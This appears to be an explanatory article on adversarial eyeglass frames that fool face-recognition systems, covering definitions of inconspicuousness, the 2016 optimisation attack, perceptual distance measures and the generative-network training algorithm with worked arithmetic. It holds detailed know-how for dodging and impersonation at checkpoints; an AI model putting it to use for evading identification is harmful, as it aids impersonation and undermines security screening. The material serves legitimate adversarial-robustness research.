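# Making adversarial examples inconspicuous with a generative network, and testing whether people notice them

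## What it means for an adversarial example to be inconspicuous

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained machine-learning model make a mistake. Most research on the subject concerns images, and much of it concerns changes too small for a person to see. A smaller body of work deals with physical objects, such as eyeglasses with a coloured pattern on the frames, that make a face-recognition system err when somebody wears them. People can see these objects, so their makers may want them to look ordinary, or *inconspicuous*, as it is usually called. Nobody has a formula for looking ordinary, so some researchers have trained generative networks on pictures of real eyeglasses and asked people to judge the designs the networks produced.

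### Classifiers and attacks on them

An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high is about 150,000 numbers. A face recogniser for 143 people turns these numbers into 143 probabilities that add up to one, and the person with the highest probability is the system's answer. Operators may set a threshold and discard any answer whose probability falls below it.

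*Adversarial ML (Update) + Understanding Privacy Valuations* (Bauer, 2019), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, gives examples of how an attack changes a classifier's probabilities. For a photograph of a lion, one classifier's top class was "lion", at 0.99. After a slight change to the pixels, it was "pelican", at 0.85. Attacks also changed the top class from "race car" (0.74) to "speedboat" (0.92) for a second image, and from "traffic light" (0.99) to "jeans" (0.89) for a third.

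In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a model to make a mistake, whether or not it resembles an unaltered original. The change does not have to be slight, so patterned eyeglasses qualify.

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the eyeglass attack that Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), the attacker can change what the camera sees but cannot tamper with the training data, because the model has already been trained. With *white-box* access, she knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. She can therefore calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift each probability the model outputs, and adjust the colours step by step. With *black-box* access, she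 can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Sharif and colleagues tested the black-box case on Face++, a commercial service that returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. They attempted four impersonations, three times each, using only digital images. All the attempts succeeded, and the average number of queries for each impersonation ranged from 25 to 134.

The attacker's goal is either *dodging* or *impersonation*. In dodging, she wants the system to recognise her as anyone but herself, so she lowers the probability of her own class. Impersonation means being recognised as one chosen person, so she raises that person's probability instead. Outside face recognition, these are called untargeted and targeted attacks. Dodging is usually easier because any wrong answer will do. When three of the researchers in the 2016 study wore their own frames in front of a camera,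 each dodged in at least 80% of the images, while their success rates for impersonation ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes attacks of this kind as evasion. Its list of well-known cases includes people in glasses whom systems misidentified "in high-security settings". The 2016 experiments were more controlled than that phrase suggests. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without exterior windows.

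Sharif and colleagues first let the attack alter every pixel of the face. It succeeded in every attempt, with a mean change per pixel of 1.7, which they thought people would probably not see. But nobody can recolour a face that precisely, and printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, much larger than the change itself. So they altered only the eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, or some 3,300 of 50,000 pixels. The colours of the frames could change a great deal, but the alteration was now in plain view. On digital images, the attack still succeeded every time in five of six experiments, and in about 92% of attempts in the sixth.

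### Two definitions

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues called an attack inconspicuous if neither people at the scene nor people looking at the sensor's data, such as a guard watching the camera feed, would notice that it was taking place. The alteration could meet this standard by being imperceptible or by being perceptible but seeming natural.

The same four authors (Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter) used the word again in December 2017, in the first version of what became *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). There, they called an object inconspicuous if it was unlikely to arouse suspicion in the context where the attacker used it.

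The two wordings are similar, but they require different evidence. The earlier one is about an event, so testing it requires people who are present, or watching the footage, and have not been warned that anything unusual is happening. The later one is about an object, so a researcher can show strangers a picture of the object and ask them about it. "Unlikely" also makes the requirement a matter of degree, which suits a study that counts answers. However, the later wording no longer names the observers, who may see very different things. A guard at a monitor sees a few hundred pixels of face, while an officer across a desk sees the surface of the frames from an arm's length away. The context in the definition has to supply that information, and a picture on a screen omits most of the context.

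The 2016 paper contained no measurements of inconspicuousness. It called the notion subjective, said only human-subject studies could measure it adequately, and left such studies to later work. It still reported that one wearer, who could not dodge a particular recogniser with the standard frames, succeeded only after the frames grew to cover 10% of the image, "at the cost of decreased inconspicuousness". That is plausible, but it was the authors' own impression. The later paper did include a user study, in which participants labelled eyeglass patterns as real or algorithmically generated. Bauer's 2019 presentation of that work still stated the requirement as the beholder not noticing the attack, as measured by a user study, but labelling patterns is a different task from noticing an attack.

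### Four claims under one word

Much of the confusion comes from running together four claims. Suppose a traveller walks up to a passport gate in adversarial frames.

One possible claim is that *the change cannot be seen*. This is imperceptibility, and it depends on a comparison with an original, which is why Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable". For the traveller, it would mean that a friend who knew her plain black frames could not tell the adversarial pair from them. A brightly patterned pair fails this test, but that may not matter, because the guard has never seen her black frames. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker's undisguised face matters as the starting point for a disguise only if the defender saw it beforehand.

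A weaker claim is that *the object looks real* compared with others of its kind, so that somebody who examines the frames takes them for a pair that an optician might sell. An object that looks real can still stand out, as genuine novelty glasses do in an office. Realism is also not strictly necessary for an object to be inconspicuous, because frames that look homemade from close up may not attract attention on a grainy video feed.

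Whether people notice an adversarial example depends on where they are and what else is on their minds. Glasses with a muted tortoiseshell pattern could pass in a queue of strangers and still draw remarks at the traveller's workplace, if she has never worn glasses there. It also matters what people notice. The guard may well notice the glasses, and even like them, without realizing that they are meant to fool the camera. The 2016 definition rules out only his noticing that purpose.

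The last claim is that *nobody acts*. A guard may find the attacker's frames odd but wave her through because the queue is long. Someone may also stop her without having thought about the glasses, which is worse for her. Sharif and colleagues observed that at a checkpoint that matches faces against expected passengers or wanted persons, a wrong name might be more likely to alert the authorities than a failure to detect any face. In their experiments, the face recognizer identified a 41-year-old man in patterned frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images. A guard who saw her name on the screen would have reason to stop him even without noticing the frames.

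A visible accessory cannot be imperceptible, but it can be inconspicuous. Under the 2017 definition, this means that people can see the object, but it is unlikely to make them suspicious where its wearer uses it. This is close to the claim that nobody notices it. Most studies measure realism instead, which is easier to ask about. Gilmer and colleagues blur the difference by defining a "non-suspicious" input as one that would appear to a human to be a real input, which makes realism and the absence of suspicion the same thing by definition. An object that looks real may often avoid suspicion too, but a high realism score does not show that it will do so in a given place.

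### When somebody is watching

An adversarial example needs to be inconspicuous only where someone's suspicion could hurt the attacker. Sharif and colleagues note that human operators monitoring a face-recognition system at an airport could easily rule out a conspicuous attack, while someone unlocking a mobile phone may not have this worry. A thief alone with a stolen phone can wear eyeglass frames in any colours he likes, so a security team would learn nothing about the danger from evidence that his frames look normal.

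Gilmer and colleagues argue that many papers assume the attacker must be stealthy without naming a situation that requires it. One of their examples is a recording that sets off a home voice assistant. Stealth matters there only if someone is present and listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud, since the reply would reveal the attack however innocent the recording sounded. In another example, a pirate alters the video of a boxing match to get past an automatic copyright filter. People watch the altered video, but they are on the pirate's side and tolerate obvious cropping. Judging whether an attack must be stealthy therefore requires knowing whether the people present are opponents, accomplices or bystanders.

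This criticism applies less to eyeglasses at a staffed gate than to most examples, because the opponent is easy to identify. The stealthy attack also has a real alternative to improve on. Sharif and colleagues noted in 2016 that heavy makeup can defeat some surveillance systems, but it draws the attention of bystanders, and the police can then respond by traditional means.

The setting also changes what counts as success for the attack on the classifier. Bauer considers eyeglass frames that cause an error in 90% of video frames. He scores this as complete success against a laptop's face login, presumably because one accepted video frame unlocks the laptop. For a protester hoping to stay unrecognised at a political demonstration, he scores it as zero, since the other 10% of video frames are enough to identify her. He concludes that attacks may not be meaningful until the context is specified.

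In 2016, Sharif and colleagues gave another reason for making attacks inconspicuous, which they called *plausible deniability*. If someone becomes suspicious, the wearer can offer an innocent explanation that an investigator cannot easily dismiss. Their example is a shopper who objects to merchants' use of face recognition. If the system fails to recognise her, she can attribute the failure to error or chance. Glasses help because people normally wear them, whereas a mask would itself need explaining.

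Some figures from the later eyeglass work, collected for another purpose, help show how believable it is for a wearer to claim that the system failed by accident. The researchers added generated eyeglasses with no attack in them to test photographs. The wearer escaped recognition in 7.81% of attempts against a recogniser for ten people and in 26.87% against one for 143 people, so ordinary-looking glasses did sometimes cause an accidental failure. After the researchers retrained both systems on faces with glasses, the rate fell to 4.60% at most, which makes the excuse weaker against a well-prepared system. The excuse is weaker still for impersonation. Even before the retraining, the harmless glasses made the wearer match a randomly picked person in 0.79% of attempts on the smaller system and in fewer than 0.01% on the larger one. Being repeatedly mistaken for one particular authorised employee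 is therefore much harder to put down to chance.

### Generative adversarial networks

Sharif and colleagues had no formula for what makes frames look real, so they used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The *generator*, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The *discriminator*, D, takes an image x and produces a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the image resembles the real examples and low if it resembles the generator's output. Training alternates between adjusting D to separate real images from generated ones and adjusting G so that D gives G's images higher scores.

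Each network has its own objective. Training makes the generator's loss as small as possible:

Loss of G = Σ log(1 − D(G(z)))

and the discriminator's gain as large as possible:

Gain of D = Σ log D(x) + Σ log(1 − D(G(z)))

The sums run over a batch of real images x and a batch of random inputs z. For one x and one z, using natural logarithms, if D gives the real pair of glasses 0.9 and the generated pair 0.1, its gain is about −0.21, close to the maximum of zero, and the generator's loss is about −0.11. If the generator improves until its pair also scores 0.9, its loss drops to about −2.30, which is the goal of training G, and the discriminator's gain drops to about −2.41. Training then adjusts D to raise its gain again.

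Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game is at its optimum when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, notes that the discriminator then outputs one half for every image, so it can do no better than chance at telling real images from generated ones. The survey adds that the alternating steps used in practice do not solve the game exactly, so a trained generator may fall short of this optimum.

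For eyeglasses, the real images are photographs of frames on sale. They serve as the *reference set*, the images used in place of a definition of "looks ordinary". An adversarial generative net (AGN) also aims to make the frames fool a fixed face recogniser. The discriminator's score bears on only one of the four claims, that the object looks real. It measures this only against the photographs in the reference set and does not reflect guards, queues or camera feeds.

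## Trying to write the requirement as a formula

Before using a GAN, Sharif and colleagues wrote rules by hand for their 2016 attack. Each rule gave a pattern a score, such as how sharply its neighbouring pixels differed. An attack already searches for the colours that minimise the classifier's loss, and it can minimise a weighted sum of that loss and the rules' scores in the same way. A rule helps only if its score is low for frames that look ordinary and high for frames that do not.

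### Keeping the change small

Most attacks on image classifiers limit the size of the change. Sharif and colleagues started from a formula by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in which x is the original image, r is the change and f(x + r) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the altered image. The attacker looks for the r that minimises

|f(x + r) − h| + κ|r|

where h is the list she wants, with 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident that it is looking at the target. The second term is the size of the change, and the constant κ sets its weight.

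Researchers usually measure the size of the changes with an Lp-norm, which reduces them to a single number. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L∞ is the largest single change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker raises four pixels of a grey image by 0.1 each, L0 is 4, L2 is 0.2 and L∞ is 0.1.

A small norm is a proxy for imperceptibility, so it has to be measured against an original, which makes it a poor fit for eyeglasses. If the original is the attacker's bare face, a plain black pair from an optician is a large change, possibly larger than a garish pair closer to her skin colour.

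### Rules for the frames

The 2016 attack instead limited where the image could change. It could recolour only the eyeglass frames, which took up about 6.5% of the face image, similar to the area that real frames cover. The frames had an ordinary shape, in a style that the eyewear industry calls "geek" frames. However, this rule does not restrict the colours, which fool the classifier.

For the colours, the researchers added a penalty on *total variation*, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If r(i, j) is the value of the pattern in row i and column j, then

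TV(r) = Σ √[(r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))²]

They gave two reasons for it. Natural images consist of smooth patches in which colours change gradually, and a camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately. Only the first reason concerns how the frames look.

In a four by four grid of grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, nine pixels have a neighbour both below and to the right, and only these count towards the penalty. In a checkerboard, each of the nine differs by 1 from both neighbours and contributes √2, so the total is about 12.73. In a gradual blend, where every row runs 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, each of the nine matches the pixel below and differs by ⅓ from the one on its right, so the total is 3. Both patterns range from black to white, but the checkerboard's penalty is about four times as high. The rule therefore discourages speckled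 patterns, which are uncommon on glasses sold by opticians.

Total variation does much worse at distinguishing a tasteful pattern from a garish one. It depends only on differences between neighbouring pixels, so a solid neon-pink frame scores zero, exactly like a solid black one. For a single row of pixels in a patterned frame, the score is the sum of the changes in red, green and blue. A slow blend from pure green to pure magenta changes each of the three values by 1, for a total of 3. A tortoiseshell row might have an amber background (red 0.8, green 0.5, blue 0.2) with five dark brown patches (0.2, 0.1, 0.05). The row crosses ten edges, each edge adds 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.15, and the total is 11.5. Softer edges would not help, because a gradual fall of 0.6 still adds up to 0.6. The tortoiseshell row is therefore penalised almost four times as much as the green and magenta one, yet "tortoise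 shell" was one of the search terms that Sharif and colleagues later used to collect pictures of real eyeglasses.

The other penalty, the *non-printability score*, keeps the colours within the range of a printer. For one pixel p̂ and a set P of printable colours, it multiplies the distances from p̂ to every colour in the set:

NPS(p̂) = Π |p̂ − p|, for all p in P

A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.2 would score 0 × 0.6 = 0, a pixel at 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a white pixel would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The researchers used 30 representative colours from a palette they had printed and photographed. The score may exclude some very vivid colours that the printer cannot reach, but any bright pink in the set scores zero, just as a dark brown does.

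### The 2016 objective

For impersonation, the complete attack looked for the pattern r that minimises

Σ softmaxloss(x + r, c) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The softmaxloss is low when the classifier gives the target class c a high probability. It is summed over a set of photographs of the attacker so that one pattern works in all of them. For dodging, the first term becomes the negative of the loss for the attacker's own class, so minimising it makes that class less likely. The search started with frames in a solid colour, such as yellow, and adjusted them in at most 300 steps. Sharif and colleagues set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25.

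These weights don't limit how large the penalties can grow. If a step lowers the loss by 0.3 but raises total variation by 1, the penalty grows by 0.15, the sum still falls by 0.15, and the attack takes the step. Solid frames start with a total variation of zero and grow busier as long as the extra pattern lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. A run of 300 steps could take more than four hours on a laptop, so the researchers did not explore the weights widely and kept values that they found effective. They had not measured how people saw the frames, so they could consider appearance in choosing the weights only by using their own judgement.

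Nothing in the formula is specific to eyeglasses, either, except the region that the attack may recolour. The rest would be the same for a necktie or a sticker.

### Capping the colour changes

An attacker can also apply the small-change rule to a solid-coloured pair of glasses instead of a bare face. If the starting pair looks ordinary and no colour value is allowed to change much, the result might look ordinary too. Sharif and colleagues tried this for their 2019 paper, using only digital images. They attacked face recognisers of two designs, VGG and OpenFace, in versions for ten people and for 143.

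In one set of runs, no pixel value could change by more than 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 31 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The researchers took this cap from earlier work, where it had produced the most powerful attack of its kind. They then raised it to 0.47, the lowest cap at which the attack worked about as well as with no cap.

| Recogniser | Dodging, cap 0.12 | Dodging, cap 0.47 | Impersonation, cap 0.12 | Impersonation, cap 0.47 | Impersonation, no cap |
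|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 37% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG, 143 people | 53% | 100% | 3% | 82% | 98% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 43% | 100% | 13% | 87% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 85% | 100% | 11% | 78% | 88% |

The test for success was strict. Dodging counted only if the probability of the attacker's own class fell below 0.01, and impersonation only if the target's probability exceeded 0.92. But these runs ignored smoothness and printability, so the attack only had to fool the classifier. The runs with the tighter cap also stopped after 100 steps instead of 300, which may account for part of the difference.

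A cap of 0.47 lets a mid-grey colour value of 0.5 move anywhere between 0.03 and 0.97, so grey frames can end up looking like almost anything. The attack became reliable only at a cap too loose to preserve the frames' appearance. In the later user study, participants marked the resulting glasses as real only 30% of the time.

### Attempts the researchers gave up

Sharif and colleagues also describe two approaches that they abandoned early on. In one, they started from solid-coloured glasses and gradually shifted the colours until the recogniser failed, while holding one or more colour channels fixed. They tried this with red, green and blue, and with hue, saturation and brightness. Holding the hue fixed would stop brown glasses from turning green or blue, but they could still become bright orange. Fixing a channel also leaves the attack fewer options, as the cap does.

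The second approach aimed for regular patterns, presumably because they look designed. The researchers used compositional pattern-producing networks, small networks that tend to draw symmetric or repeating designs, together with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far. But real eyeglasses need not be symmetric. The blotches on a tortoiseshell pair, for example, rarely match from left to right. Requiring symmetry would therefore reject many real frames, and a symmetric pattern can still be ugly.

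The paper reports that these attempts either had limited success, both at looking inconspicuous and at fooling the recogniser, or failed completely. It gives no success rates. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), by other researchers, describes the same difficulty, listing fake eyeglasses among attacks that are "difficult to even mathematically specify".

### Close in norm but different to the eye

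Norms often don't match people's judgments of similarity even when, unlike with the eyeglasses, there is an original to compare with. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared images of handwritten digits and found a 3 and a 7 that differed in only 63 pixels. Some pairs of different digits were closer together than a digit was to a noisy copy of itself, as measured by L0, L2 and L1 (the sum of the sizes of all changes). L∞ did better in this example because the different digits had at least one pixel that differed by almost the full range.

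Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the complaint by asking whether closeness in norm is *necessary* for two images to look alike, meaning that all similar-looking pairs are close, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that all close pairs look alike.

A small norm is not necessary for a changed picture to look like the original, because people barely notice when a picture shifts or turns slightly, even though nearly every pixel value changes. The paper points to two such pictures from earlier work, a dog and a horse in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each still looked like its original, but a norm limit would exclude both, because at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

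To test sufficiency, the researchers recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one for each norm. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. Some saw unaltered images, others saw adversarial examples made to fool only a classifier, and the rest saw images about as close to the originals in norm but meant to mislead people too. If separate groups disagree about what two images show, the images cannot look alike.

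For L0, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average. The images meant to fool only the classifier came from an existing automatic attack, which changed 4.90%. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. An algorithm kept the distance from the original fixed while raising structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, for some images and lowering it for others.

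| Norm and distance | Correct labels, unaltered images | Correct labels, images made to fool the classifier | Correct labels, images made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were confident in their answers, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, because a few well-placed pixels had made a clear picture of another digit. For the photographs, confidence dropped to about 3, so those participants probably found the images hard to make out. The L∞ result also qualifies Goodfellow's comparison, since even the images meant to look unchanged lowered accuracy from 91% to 79%.

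Sharif and colleagues claim only that the norm limits would permit visible attacks, not that published attacks are visible. They used two datasets of tiny images, and chose the L2 distance limit of 6 themselves because they found no published limit. A lower limit might keep all images looking alike, but attacks might then fail too, as they often did on the eyeglasses at 0.12. Correct labels are also a weak sign of similarity, because someone can recognise a horse and still see that the picture is damaged. Sharif and colleagues mention this, and say that finding out whether airport security staff would spot a disguised person requires a different measurement.

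Newer attacks can also meet the same norm limit yet differ in how visible they are to people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that take both images and text, all with the same cap on the largest change. Ten participants each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks against each other but do not measure how often people would notice any of them alone.

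### Distances that imitate perception

If norms are the wrong measure, a better one might solve the problem. SSIM was an early candidate, but the 2018 paper found that it can rate similarity too low or too high. It was only 0.36 for the slightly altered horse, which people would call the same picture. When the researchers swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, it was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a copy of the same photograph with some noise.

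Combining several measures does not necessarily help. If a genuine tortoiseshell frame fails the smoothness rule, it still fails when other rules are added to that one. Accepting any frame that passes at least one rule has the opposite fault, because a single lenient rule is enough to admit a neon frame.

A stronger candidate is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, took up the finding that norms are a poor approximation of human perception and proposed LPIPS as a replacement. It passes both images through a neural network trained to classify pictures, collects the outputs of the network's internal layers, and scales them so that large layers do not dominate. If φ(x) is the resulting list of numbers for image x, the distance is

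d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

This is still an L2 distance, but it is computed from the network's responses to the images rather than from their pixels. These responses reflect edges, textures and shapes, which matter more to people than individual pixel values do.

Laidlaw and colleagues asked online workers to judge seven kinds of alteration, including recolouring and small spatial distortions, and found that LPIPS correlated well with their answers for all seven. They also trained a classifier on attacks that stayed within an LPIPS limit. Against five kinds of attack together, the classifier was right 32.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% after training on L2 attacks and 0.5% on L∞ attacks. This suggests that an LPIPS limit covers far more of the changes people overlook than either norm does.

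Later work mostly agrees that LPIPS is an improvement, but not that a low value means people won't notice the change. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) ranks LPIPS and similar measures above Lp-norms and SSIM, but adds that adversarial changes can fool LPIPS itself. This is a serious weakness here because an attacker who minimises LPIPS is searching for images with low scores, and may find ones where the score is wrong.

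Image compression can produce misleading scores. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports lower LPIPS values for JPEG compression than for its own attack, even though the compression left significant artefacts. SSIM and LPIPS also disagreed in that study. Two versions of the attack both had an SSIM of around 0.96, but their LPIPS values were about 0.24 and 0.38.

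There is also no agreed value below which a change is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has average LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at three successively looser norm caps. The paper says a low value supports a claim of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility". *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) puts its attack's average of 0.067 in context by comparing it with harmless edits, which gave 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG. The changes to some images were still perceptible on close inspection, so the paper does not call the attack invisible.

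For eyeglasses, the bigger obstacle is that LPIPS also compares an altered image with its original. Even ordinary glasses change how a face looks, and a good perceptual distance should reflect that change. Laidlaw and colleagues note that adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that fool a classifier, can fall outside their perceptual limit because people can see them. Adversarial glasses are visible too, and measuring visibility doesn't show whether they look suspicious.

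A recent definition deals with this by putting people into the formula. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on human observers, warn that automated measures predict human perception poorly. They require instead that

|average rating of altered images − average rating of real images| ≤ Δ

where people rate each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Δ is 0.2 in their experiments. Real images from the same source set the standard, so no one has to compare an altered image with its own original, and the same test could work for glasses. An attack cannot minimise this quantity as it minimises total variation, though, because every new pattern would need a new round of human ratings.

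## Learning the requirement from real examples

After giving up on hand-written rules, Sharif and colleagues turned to the adversarial generative net (AGN), which they present as a way to meet an objective that is "hard to specify precisely". A discriminator can quickly score the thousands of patterns that an attack tries, which would be too many for a panel of people to rate.

### Two aims for one generator

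An AGN has three networks. The generator G turns 25 random numbers between −1 and 1 into a picture of eyeglass frames, 64 by 176 pixels in size. The discriminator D scores how closely the picture resembles the real examples. F is the face recogniser the attacker wants to fool. Training changes the weights of G and D but not F, because the attacker will encounter the same recogniser later.

Training adjusts G to minimise

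Loss of G − κ · Σ LossF(x + G(z))

The loss of G is the ordinary GAN loss, Σ log(1 − D(G(z))), which falls as the discriminator's score rises. In the other term, x is a photograph of the attacker and x + G(z) is the same photograph with the frames on her face. The plus sign is loose notation, since the frames replace the pixels beneath them. LossF is high when the recogniser makes the error the attacker wants. It has a minus sign in front because training is meant to raise it, despite its name. The constant κ balances the two aims.

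For dodging, with Fₐ as the probability of the attacker's own class,

LossF = Σ Fᵢ − Fₐ, for all i ≠ a

and for impersonation, with Fₜ as the probability of the target,

LossF = Fₜ − Σ Fᵢ, for all i ≠ t

The probabilities add up to one, so these reduce to 1 − 2Fₐ and 2Fₜ − 1. If the recogniser gives the attacker's own name a probability of 0.95, the dodging value is −0.9, and if it gives her name 0.01, the value is 0.98. How the rest of the probability is divided among other people doesn't affect the value. Sharif and colleagues chose these formulas because training converged faster than with the losses they had tried from earlier work, including the one in their 2016 attack.

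The 2016 attack adjusted the colours of a single pair of frames. Training an AGN instead adjusts the weights of a network that produces a different pair for every list of random numbers, so one training run can yield many attacks.

As in an ordinary GAN, training alternates. Each round takes a batch of real eyeglass images and has the generator produce an equal number of new ones. On even rounds, the algorithm updates D to separate the two groups better. On odd rounds, it first checks whether the generated frames already fool the recogniser, and if they do, it stops and returns G. Otherwise it updates G as follows:

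1. It calculates d₁, the direction in which the colours of the generated frames would have to change to raise D's score.
2. It places the frames on randomly chosen photographs of the attacker, runs the recogniser, and calculates d₂, the direction that would raise LossF.
3. It shortens the longer of d₁ and d₂ until both have the same Euclidean norm, or length.
4. It combines them into d = κ · d₁ + (1 − κ) · d₂.
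5. It changes the weights of G so that the frames move in the direction d.

If the recogniser never gives way, training ends after a set number of epochs, which are complete passes through the eyeglass images.

### One update in numbers

A real update involves more than 30,000 colour values per pair of frames. To show the arithmetic, this example uses only two, the red and blue values of one patch, with invented gradients.

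The realism direction d₁ is (0.2, 0), with length 0.2. Adding red would make the patch look more like the real examples, and changing the blue would make no difference. The fooling direction d₂ is (−3, 4), with length √(9 + 16) = 5. The recogniser is more likely to err if the patch has less red and a lot more blue.

The shorter length is 0.2, so d₁ stays as it is and d₂ shrinks by a factor of 0.2 / 5 = 0.04, to (−0.12, 0.16). With κ = 0.25, the value that Sharif and colleagues used, the combined direction is

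d = 0.25 · (0.2, 0) + 0.75 · (−0.12, 0.16) = (0.05, 0) + (−0.09, 0.12) = (−0.04, 0.12)

The patch becomes bluer and slightly less red, although more red would have looked more realistic. The discriminator only reduces the drop in red, from 0.09 to 0.04.

Without the scaling, the result would have been (0.05, 0) + (−2.25, 3) = (−2.2, 3). The fooling part would have been 75 times as long as the realism part, so the discriminator would have had almost no influence. With the scaling, the ratio is three to one whatever the original lengths were.

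This matters most when the frames look least real. D computes its score by squeezing a raw number into the range from 0 to 1, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that raw number is −D. If the score for a pair of frames drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the size of the slope drops from 0.5 to 0.01 too. The realism gradient therefore tends to fade as the frames become more obviously artificial, when a correction would be most useful. Scaling keeps the realism gradient's share at a quarter even then. It also shortens the combined step, but Adam, the optimisation method that Sharif and colleagues used, adapts its step sizes to recent gradients, so the balance between the two directions probably matters more than their length.

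### Which way κ points

The paper uses κ in two incompatible ways. A higher κ favours fooling in the objective, where it multiplies the fooling term, but favours realism in the algorithm, where it multiplies the realism direction. At κ = 0.25, the objective would give realism four times the weight of fooling, while the algorithm gives fooling three times the weight of realism.

In both the text's explanation and the algorithm, a κ near zero puts more weight on fooling the recogniser, so the published eyeglasses presumably come from a setting that favoured fooling by three to one. Anyone who rebuilt the attack from the equation alone, with the published value of κ, would get a generator much closer to an ordinary eyeglass generator.

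The equation also leaves out the scaling, so swapping κ for 1 − κ doesn't fully reconcile the two versions. In the worked example, the algorithm weighted the original gradients by 0.25 and 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03, which corresponds to κ = 0.12 in the equation. If the fooling gradient had been 1 long instead of 5, κ would have been 0.6. No fixed κ gives both results, so the algorithm is the better description of what the researchers did.

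They chose κ and the learning rate by trying a grid of values and picking the best compromise between fooling the recogniser, inconspicuousness and run time. Someone still had to judge the frames by eye, as with the penalty weights in 2016.

### The eyeglasses that define "ordinary"

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2017) describe building the reference set in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, an earlier version of the same work. They sent 430 queries to Google's image search, combining words such as "eyeglasses" and "eyewear" with colours, styles and brands, and received 26,520 images. Some showed cups, vases or company logos. Others showed glasses on people's faces or against dark backgrounds, and the researchers found these images hard to model with a generative network.

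To remove these, they labelled 250 images by hand and trained a classifier to keep only images of unworn eyeglasses on a white background. It had 100% precision (everything it kept was suitable) and 65% recall (it kept about two thirds of the suitable images). This left 8,340 images. If the recall figure held for the whole collection, the filter also discarded roughly 4,500 suitable images, and there is no way to tell whether they resembled the ones it kept.

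The remaining glasses differed in shape and angle, which made them hard to align with a face during training. The researchers therefore transferred the texture of each frame to one fixed silhouette, using a method that builds a new surface from small matching pieces of the old one. The method is partly random, so they ran it twice for each picture and got 16,680 training images. They also shifted every colour to the nearest one their printer could produce, so the examples served the same purpose as the 2016 non-printability score.

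"Looks ordinary" now means "resembles these 16,680 images", so every choice in collecting them affects what counts as ordinary. Doubling the images added no new designs, so the set contains at most 8,340 designs, and fewer if the search returned the same frames more than once. The researchers separated the frames from the white background by brightness, which may have worked badly for white or transparent glasses.

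Every real example has the same outline, so the discriminator never learns what an odd outline looks like. This does little harm as long as the generator can produce only that outline. Sharif and colleagues also trained generators for six other shapes, and three of them fooled the recognisers about as well as the original. But an attacker could not use a discriminator trained on one outline to find out which of the shapes would look strange.

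The texture transfer keeps small details but may lose the overall arrangement. For example, some real frames are dark along the top and clear underneath, and a method that matches small pieces can scatter the dark and clear areas. The results also lack thickness, shine, lenses and hinges.

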